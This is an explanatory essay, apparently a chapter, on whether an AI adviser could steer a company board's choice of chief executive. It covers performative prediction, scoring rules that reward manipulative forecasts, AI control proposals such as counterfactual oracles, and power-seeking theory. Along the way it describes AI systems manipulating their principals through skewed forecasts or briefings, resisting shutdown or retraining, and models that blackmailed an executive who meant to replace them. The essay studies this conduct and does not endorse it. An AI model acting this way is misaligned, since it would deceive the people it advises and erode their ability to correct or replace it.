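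*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts individual people's choices. Binz and colleagues built it by training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each kind of task. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

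Critics questioned what Centaur had learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task with an instruction to pick a particular option, and found that the model often still gave answers that suited the original task. In the original tests, Centaur predicted each choice after seeing what the person had done up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) had it produce whole sequences by continuing from its own earlier choices, and its behaviour drifted away from that of people.

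### From forecasting events to forecasting effects

Skill at forecasting events only partly carries over to forecasting what an action would change. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions. Bright Line Watch saw a similar failure in 2026, when it asked forecasters to assume an event had happened, such as the prosecution of a leading opposition figure, and estimate what would follow. FutureSearch's system did not apply the assumption in one of its written explanations.

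Those questions are also easier than the ones a steering system faces, because they are only about what tends to accompany an event. Dynomight saw the same weakness in Hanson's market. Alexander's possible remedy is to forecast every combination of the background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to forecast but only moderately expensive for an AI system. This works only if the list includes the conditions that matter. Adding combinations will not help if the chair has privately decided to retire and the system has no information about that decision. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that no study has measured how well it works.

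The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe its effect directly. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but expects the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting to be similar in both. This may not hold for boardrooms, where much depends on personal loyalties that a strategy game may not reproduce.

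Boards also offer few cases to learn from. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage over people is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. But a board that has dismissed one chief executive in twenty years provides almost no frequencies, and the records of other boards may not apply to it. Directors may also change their votes if they learn that the system has predicted them. This problem arises much less often with contest questions about vehicle deliveries or stock prices.

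A system that picks the best-looking of many options tends to overestimate that option's effect, an error Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose the system drafts 100 briefings, none of which would affect the vote, and its estimate of each one's effect has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the best-looking draft will appear to shift the vote by about 12.5 points. The system can correct for this by shrinking its estimates towards zero, but the right amount of shrinkage depends on how large its errors usually are. Contest scores do not measure the size of its errors in estimating the effects of briefings.

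### A plan of ten steps

Errors also accumulate when a plan depends on several predictions in a row. Suppose a plan to replace the chief executive has ten steps, such as getting an item onto the agenda, winning over one director and then another, and each works 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the plan, the chance of success is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or 35%. At 80% per step it would be about 11%.

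A system that checks the result of each step and plans again can do much better. If it can retry a failed step once, and each try has a 90% chance of success, then each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and a ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. How much retrying helps depends heavily on how much damage a failed step does.

| After a failed step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
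|---|---|
| The plan is over | 35% |
| Half of failures end the plan, and the rest allow another try, as often as needed | 58% |
| One more try, which works 50% of the time | 60% |
| One more try, which works 90% of the time | 90% |

The 50% row may be more realistic than the 90% row, because a step often fails for a reason that will remain the next time. If the system has misjudged what a director cares about, its second approach to her will probably rest on the same mistake. A failure may also alert a director that a briefing was meant to pressure her. She might then tell the others, and no further planning would help the system after that.

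To revise its plan, a system also needs to know what happened. Centaur predicted people well when it was given their real choices, but its predictions drifted when it wasn't, and a system with no information about how the directors reacted would have the same problem. The freight company's adviser gets this feedback because its job includes reading the minutes and preparing the next briefing. It also may not need ten steps. Getting one director to pay more attention or changing the order of two votes takes only one or two, and if each step has a 90% chance of success, two steps have an 81% chance of both succeeding, even without a second try.

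### Limits to social prediction

Some researchers doubt that better systems will ever foresee much of what people do. In the 1980s Tetlock began collecting testable political and economic predictions from experts. The results were published in 2005, and Harford says they show that the experts were barely better than random guessing. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

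The Fragile Families Challenge is a stronger argument for a limit, because many teams worked with the same rich data (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data covered more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

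Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They distinguished errors that more families or better methods could reduce, because they come from learning too little from the data, from errors that no method could remove, because something important happened after the last survey or the survey never asked about it.

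Recent AI results show that careful forecasters can do much better than Tetlock's experts on questions about the coming months, and that machines can now match the best forecasters. The results don't test five-year forecasts, because the contests finish within months. Metaculus's spring 2026 questions, for example, all resolved between January and May. The results also don't show that a system could have predicted the lost jobs in the Fragile Families data, since a better method would still lack whatever the surveys missed. A board's vote next month is easier to predict, because the adviser has last week's emails instead of a survey from six years earlier and only needs to rank two briefings correctly.

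The gain from steering also depends on how the new chief executive would treat the system, which is harder to foresee than the vote. The vote may be weeks away, but a decision about the system's role could come years later and would depend partly on what AI can do by then. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it solved one in November.

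## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The freight company's adviser can affect the events it forecasts, because the directors read its estimate of the chief executive's chances before they vote. A bot in a forecasting contest rarely has such influence. A system that has it could come to steer events even if its developers only ever asked it for accurate forecasts.

A performative prediction is one whose publication or use changes the chance of the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning with the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), says that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody acts on changes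 nothing. The review also notes that influence is sometimes the purpose of a prediction, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose that the chief executive's chance of being ousted depends on the forecast the directors read. If the system announces probability p, the true chance becomes

q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

These numbers are invented, and they give the forecast a lot of influence. If a system ignores this influence and announces 30%, the true chance becomes 45%. If its developers retrain it on the results from many such boards, it will announce 45%, and the true chance will become 52.5%. Each round of retraining halves the remaining gap to 60%, the only self-consistent forecast, and the forecasts settle there because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

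Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, meaning that it is the best possible forecast of the outcomes that follow from its own publication. They prove that retraining leads to a stable prediction if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the formula for measuring errors meets certain conditions. A performatively optimal prediction is the one with the best expected score once the forecaster's influence on the outcome is counted. In their notation, it minimises the performative risk

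PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for its loss and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes after people have acted on its predictions. A stable model minimises the loss with D held fixed. An optimal model can also lower its loss by changing D.

The difference matters for the board. The expected Brier loss of announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

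The loss falls as p rises. It is 0.24 for the honest, self-consistent forecast of 60% and 0.20 for a forecast of 100%, so the best-scoring forecast is 100%. That forecast makes the ouster 80% likely, so it is wrong by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster normally gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. This guarantee depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Without it, the rule can reward a forecaster for influencing the event.

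Other proper rules have the same problem to different degrees. The logarithmic rule, which developers use in training language models, gives an infinite penalty for announcing certainty and being wrong, so a report of 100% never scores best here. The best-scoring report is about 82%, which makes the ouster about 71% likely.

None of this requires the forecaster to prefer a different chief executive. If the current one were safer to begin with, and the true chance of an ouster were 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 40% and the expected Brier loss would be 0.2 + 0.1p. The best report would then be 0%, which lowers the chance of an ouster to 20%. The scoring rule rewards making the outcome more certain, so it works against a leader in trouble and protects one who is fairly secure. With this much influence, the best report switches from 0% to 100% when the first number in the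 formula rises above 0.25. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an extreme example of the preference for predictability, noting that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

How strongly the rule rewards pushing depends on how much the forecast moves the vote. In each row below the self-consistent forecast is 60%.

| Effect of a ten-point rise in the forecast on the chance of an ouster | Forecast with the best expected Brier score | Resulting chance of an ouster |
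|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 61% | 60% |
| 3 points | 67.5% | 62% |
| 4 points | 80% | 68% |
| 5 points | 100% | 80% |

An adviser therefore gains almost nothing by exaggerating if the directors mostly ignore it, but the gain grows quickly as they come to rely on it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the board's problem is a general one. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one, and under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the two almost never coincide. In the paper's simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, though it was below 0.08 in half the cases.

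A good track record does not show that a forecaster has left events alone. A large enough record would expose the forecaster that reports 100%, because only 80 in 100 of the executives it said would leave would do so. But exactly 60 in 100 of the self-consistent forecaster's executives would leave, so an auditor would find its forecasts perfectly accurate, even though announcing 0% would have left the chance at 30%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

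### Forecasts that feed a decision

A board could try to avoid the problem by asking for a conditional forecast of what would happen if it chose each option. The system's influence on the board's choice would then no longer make any single forecast come true, but the forecasts would still influence which option the board chooses.

Hanson's proposed markets have this weakness. In *Prediction Markets*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he pairs his original market with a second whose trades are called off if the chief executive leaves, and the board compares the two prices. His slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "incentives to bias" among the potential problems.

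Say the freight company's shares will be worth $50 if the chief executive stays and $48 if she goes. An analyst who wants her out gives a false forecast of $44 if she stays and an honest forecast of $48 if she goes. The board believes the analyst and dismisses the chief executive. The shares then trade at $48, and the analyst has a perfect record because nobody can test the $44 forecast.

The same trick works in a market. A trader sells shares, in trades that count only if she stays, until the price falls to $44. If the board dismisses her, the market cancels those trades and the trader loses nothing. Other traders can see that $44 is too low, but the market will cancel their purchases too if she goes, so buying pays only if she keeps her job. The first trader risks a loss if the price recovers and she stays, because the trader will have sold shares worth $50 for $44.

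An AI system can now supply both prices without a market, but the same gap remains. FutureSearch's median forecast for Tesla's share price in August 2029 was $430 if the board kept Elon Musk as CEO and $320 if it replaced him, and only one of those forecasts can be checked.

The analyst had a reason to want the chief executive gone, but a forecaster with no such reason can also gain by misleading the board. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only by improving the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert pushes the forecast for B below 70%. The expert then profits because the manager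 hires A, the worse developer.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. Hudson retells their example, in which one action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast and scores the forecaster by the logarithmic rule. An honest forecaster sees the 50% action chosen and expects a score of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A forecaster who claims that this action has only a 20% chance sees the other one chosen and expects

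0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56,

which is better. It pays to steer the decision maker towards the more predictable failure.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this. A rule that favours success can, at least with a single forecaster and two outcomes. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives such a rule. If P is the forecast chance of success for the chosen action, the forecaster receives 2P − P² for a success and −P² for a failure. An honest forecaster then expects P², which is 0.25 for the better action in the example and about 0.06 for the worse one, so the forecaster also expects to gain more from the better action. But the board must agree in advance on what counts as success, and directors arguing about a chief executive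 often disagree about that. Othman and Sandholm also showed that no rule works in a market with many traders if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues found a way to make traders in such a market report their true forecasts. The decision maker must give every action some chance of being taken, and must divide each score by the chance of the action that was taken. A board that wanted to keep its chief executive might dismiss her anyway with probability 1%, and multiply the scores by 100 when it did. Forecasts for the unlikely decision then matter as much as the others, and traders gain nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues also proved that a market can strictly reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being taken. As the chance of an action shrinks towards zero, the largest sum the board might have to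 pay out grows without limit.

Few boards would dismiss a good chief executive at random. An AI system can be scored without money, which removes the payout problem, but Hudson notes that very small probabilities then require very large amounts of training data.

### Whether ordinary training rewards influence

A model will not necessarily learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts, even if doing so would improve its score. The simplest reason is that developers train most predictive models on past data. If a model forecasts a 2019 board vote during training, the result is already fixed, so an exaggerated forecast only makes its score worse.

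Retraining on newer data changes this less than one might expect. After the system announces 30% and the boards vote, ordinary training adjusts the model towards whatever forecast would have fitted those votes. It doesn't favor forecasts that would have made the votes easier to predict. In the board example, this process leads to 60%, not 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for several training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast.

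The training method can undo this protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes an incentive that exists from one that a learner responds to. In one of its tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. The program can therefore accept a worse score now for better scores later. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did this.

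The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make the sacrifice, even though the researchers measured performance the same way as before. In a simulated news service, the same method made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that better predictors may be more prone to it. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, the result does not show how large the effect would be in a real service.

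Selection was not the only cause. In another test, the researchers set programs to maximize only their immediate reward, but in three of five runs using a standard method called Q-learning, the programs still persistently gave up immediate reward for later reward.

Companies that buy forecasts may select advisers in a similar way without meaning to. Suppose many boards in the freight company's position try two advisers, one that reports 60% and one that reports 100%. If they compare only Brier scores, the second adviser wins, with a loss of 0.20 against 0.24, and its developer gets the contracts. This can happen even if nobody designed the adviser to influence the boards. Hudson lists this kind of economic competition as one route to performative prediction. Another is a system that considers several possible forecasts, predicts how readers would react to each, and picks the one with the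 best expected score.

The problem could also arise in a model trained only on fixed past data, and this possibility challenges the reassuring argument most directly. For a 2019 vote, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best after people react" give the same answer, because the outcome is already fixed. Training therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the first policy from one that follows the second, and their forecasts differ only once people start reading them. A sceptic can answer that the second policy requires the model to work out its own influence, which never helped it in training, so there is little reason for training to produce it. It seems to me that evidence has yet to settle whether a model trained only on old data would learn the second policy.

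In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) hope to build models that only predict. They want these models to treat their task as predicting a fixed source of data, which they compare to a set of cameras on the world. They doubted that the models of the time forecast the future, because GPT-3.5 tended to write as if from the present even when told to write from a later date. One remedy they suggest is to train on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts what comes next. The model still cannot affect these documents, because they already exist. But they point out that a model may be unsure when its data collection stopped. If it expects the source to include documents written after people have read its forecasts, its forecasts can affect what it is predicting.

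Developers might also deliberately reward influence to make forecasts more accurate. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that stability is not enough for this, because methods that find stable predictions can end up with the worst possible performative risk. It recommends minimising that risk directly. This is reasonable for a traffic forecast, since drivers may not mind being nudged into a predictable pattern, but for the freight company's board it would lead to the forecast of 100%.

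The reassuring argument is therefore strong for a model trained only on old data, but weak for a system that developers select, search over or reward based on its live results. The experiments behind the worry used small artificial environments, although in some tests language models have changed labels because of the consequences those labels would have.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it. The paper uses "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, and calls this design a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. The oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers, so its best policy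 is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

The main drawback of an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast is that the forecast can be wrong once people read it. If a chief executive's chance of being ousted is 30% when nobody reads the forecast but 45% once the directors do, the oracle still reports 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's errors fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

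A forecast of what would happen if no one read it may be the right kind for a warning. A board that asks whether the company will run out of cash wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. But the board must sometimes go without the forecast, and in those cases it must not ask another oracle the same question, or the first oracle's forecast will take the second one's influence into account. The oracle also learns only from the cases where its forecast is hidden, so to learn whether a new chief executive would help, the board would have to appoint one in some of those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the model that the system plans with, so the board always gets its answer. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well that model predicts what would happen without the forecast.

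Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers, mainly to stop it from persuading people to release it. A "yes" or "no" is unlikely to do that, but it could still bring down a chief executive if the question is whether she will be gone by spring. They acknowledge that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where an unlikely answer can become likely once the oracle gives it.

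Changing the scoring rule can remove or limit the reward for manipulation in some cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that removes this reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule will keep the best-scoring report as close as desired to the true probability of a yes-or-no event. Such rules penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast badly at probabilities where errors barely affect its score. No proper rule can give the same guarantee when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when a board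 is choosing between the present chief executive, the operations chief and an outsider.

Training that treats outcomes as fixed avoids those extremes and leads to self-consistent forecasts, but there may be several of them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Repeated retraining leads to 10% if the starting forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above. The system is honest in both cases and isn't choosing between the forecasts for any purpose, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as a safety advantage. But what happens to a bank, or a chief executive, would still depend heavily on where training happened to begin.

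Hudson instead makes forecasters compete. At least two of them give conditional forecasts for every action the board could take, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If a lie leads the board to a more predictable decision, everyone's score improves equally and the gain cancels out.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose that both forecasters say the better action has a 20% chance of success instead of the true 50%. The decision maker takes the other action and both score zero. If one forecaster switches to the truth, the decision maker takes the better action, because it goes by the more favourable forecast for each action. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecaster then expects to score about −0.69 and the other about −0.92, a lead of about 0.22. Each therefore has a reason to report the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no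 forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the forecasts for the best action are honest and the decision maker chooses that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of competition has that effect, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

The arithmetic also works for the single forecast of an ouster. If the directors see the average of two forecasts, and one forecaster reports 60% while the other reports p, the second forecaster's expected Brier loss exceeds the first's by 0.5(p − 0.6)². This difference is smallest when the second forecaster also reports 60%. Competition therefore removes the reward for exaggeration, but an honest forecast still affects the vote.

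Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and trained the models so that they could learn from their influence on the user's choice of action. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, the user's results and the models' accuracy across all actions kept improving. Competition also reversed manipulation that a model had already learned.

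The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information, and they guarantee little about forecasts for actions that nobody takes. The listed actions also need to be detailed, because "Replace the chief executive" leaves open who takes over and when, and the forecasts could steer those choices. Hudson shows that the board could halve a long list with each round of questions, so choosing among 1,024 detailed plans would take ten rounds.

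A harder problem is that the forecasters must care only about their scores. In the example, a forecaster gains 0.22 points by telling the truth, which would not be enough to keep it honest if it expected the other decision to bring something it valued more. Two copies of one model would probably share any such aim, so neither would have a reason to correct the other.

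## Why an AI system might want different leaders

An AI adviser could have a reason to accept a worse score if a change of chief executive got it something it valued more. The third premise is that some systems value such things more than their scores. A system "wants" a new leader, in this sense, if it picks actions because they make a new leader more likely, whether or not it feels anything.

Sometimes a system's reason for wanting a different leader is specific to its aim. A system that pursues punctual deliveries above everything else might want the operations chief to lead because that person would hire more drivers. An outsider would have to know the system's aim to predict that preference. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different aims would seek many of the same things, because those things help with almost any aim. If this idea is right, many systems might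 favour the same kind of leader, and an outsider could predict this without knowing their ultimate aims.

### What a leader can give or take away

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, in 2012, both expected an intelligent agent to protect its survival, keep its desires unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately desired. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system's goal would not necessarily be harmless.

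A company's leaders can switch off an AI adviser or replace it with a competitor's system, and then it can no longer pursue its aim. They can order retraining, which might give it a different aim. They can also limit the files it reads, or give it more computing power and a budget. An adviser that pursues punctual deliveries and one that pursues a high share price could therefore both benefit if an operations chief who wants to widen the system's role took over. They would have the same reason to protect a chief executive who already treated them generously. In experiments, some language models have blackmailed an executive who intended to replace them.

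Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system would have reason to resist retraining that changes its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving them, but only in the sense that an agent is more likely than not to do so.

### Counting the aims that favour a successor

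Suppose the current chief executive would only let the system keep writing briefings, while the operations chief, a possible successor, would let it choose between setting prices, approving spending and planning routes. How much the system values each of these four futures depends on its aim. Since nobody knows the aim, let each value be a random number between 0 and 1. Each future is then equally likely to be the best, so for three quarters of possible aims, the system's best future is one that only the operations chief would allow.

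Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. The power of a state is then how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

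V* is the total reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted perfectly, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for the state it is already in, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over goals drawn from some distribution. In the example, if the system stays permanently in whichever future it enters, its POWER is 0.5 under the present chief executive, the average of one random draw, and 0.75 under the operations chief, the average of the highest of three draws.

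The counting argument works without assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Turner and colleagues take any goal and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the four futures are worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, there are 24 arrangements. The present chief executive's future gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, and one of the successor's futures gets it in the other 18. Any four different values give the same count. More generally, suppose the options that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of all those that another opens up. Under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements then favour the first action as the second.

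An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so it has only one possible future. Turner and colleagues show that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent does better by staying alive under most reward functions, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring.

The theorems cover agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely act perfectly and that designers try to choose good goals. They also say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more POWER (0.75 against 0.67) is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Replacing the chief executive could also be a detour if the board would widen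 the system's role when asked.

The three-quarters figure also depends on who chooses among the successor's three futures. If the operations chief chooses, and the system can neither predict nor influence the choice, then the system is comparing one random value with the average of three others. Each is equally likely to be higher, so only half of aims favour the successor. Gallow proves that this holds for any two one-off acts with different expected consequences, if the agent's desires are random. A successor who is merely unpredictable therefore gives the system no general motive to change leaders. A successor who would give the system more discretion might, because Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later.

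Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, an agent with random desires picks the act that leaves least to chance 38% of the time and the act that leaves most to chance 29% of the time. This bias would slightly favour a chief executive whose habits the system already knows. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. In an online exchange, a critic objected that most random goals would benefit from gaining control early and using it later. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what random desires would favour in that decision.

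### What the change would cost

So far the change of leader has cost the system nothing. In practice an attempt might take time from the system's assigned work, or conflict with something else it values, such as honesty. If the cost is c, measured on the same scale of 0 to 1 as the futures, the share of aims that favour the change is

0.75 − c + c⁴/4.

| Cost of the change | Share of aims that favour it |
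|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

The risk of failure also reduces the share of aims for which trying to replace the directors is worthwhile. Suppose the directors would switch the system off if an attempt to replace them failed, and that being switched off is worth 0 to the system. The share of aims for which an attempt is worthwhile is then 0.75 times the chance of success, or 37.5% at even odds.

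Agents will therefore not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful to them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios give an AI system one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents have several and must compromise among them.

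Thorstad mainly argues that the leading arguments fail to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. The concern about the freight company depends on a much weaker claim. A system whose scruples would stop it from seizing control of a country might still reorder accurate facts in a briefing, which takes almost no effort. The likely downside for the system is therefore small, nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But the gain may also be small, and if the operations chief would offer only a slightly better role, even a small downside could outweigh it.

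Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. If that position widens the range in every direction, every agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that gaining money, energy or computing power may come close to widening the range in every direction.

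Few pairs of leaders would be this easy to compare. The operations chief might give the system a budget but cut off its access to customer complaints, so each leader would offer something the other does not. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The prediction sometimes depends on the kind of goals the agent has, such as whether they make it hard to please, because it finds most outcomes bad, or easy to please.

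In the example with four futures, suppose that changing the chief executive lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5. If one future is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, 75% of the arrangements still favour the successor. If three futures are worth 1 and one is worth 0, only 25% do. A system that places a high value on most futures would therefore usually favour keeping the present chief executive.

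Tarsney thinks the idea predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal and could justify large sacrifices. It may predict little where many parties are powerful, because seeking power there is risky and closes off other options. The freight company is in this second situation, since its chief executive answers to a board, lenders, customers and courts. The operations chief could not give the system anything close to absolute power.

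Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the bias any larger. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses instrumental convergence to support its argument about human override, concedes that the size of the bias is an open question.

### Aims that come from training

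Drawing an AI system's goals at random is a way to represent ignorance about them, but developers train systems for particular tasks. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to ask what would follow even if goals were random. Thorstad makes it one of his main objections. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Likewise, we can infer little about which values training will give a system by counting how many arrangements of its values favour power.

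The count also depends on how one divides up the futures. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument predicts that most agents will go in. Similarly, if the present chief executive's single future at the freight company is split into ten that differ only in the typeface of the briefings, and each gets its own random value, then 10 of the 13 futures are hers and keeping her is best under 77% of aims. Counting the ten as one, on the grounds that a sensible system would value them almost equally, assumes some knowledge of the system's values, and the counting argument was attractive because it required none.

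Training can produce aims that nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI adviser trained on executives' ratings of its briefings might similarly learn to pursue high ratings, which would give it a reason to prefer whichever candidate rated it more generously. A system that had learned to do whatever job the board gave it would have little reason to prefer either candidate.

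Thorstad replies that such failures mostly come from very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better, and when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. That refusal is weak evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has asked it about morality.

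If this depends on training, the risk is also distributed in a way that the three-quarters figure doesn't reflect. A developer trains a model once and sells it to many companies. If there is a 10% chance that the training goes wrong in this way, then probably either all the boards that use the model will have the problem or none will, rather than one in ten.

### How often current models seek power

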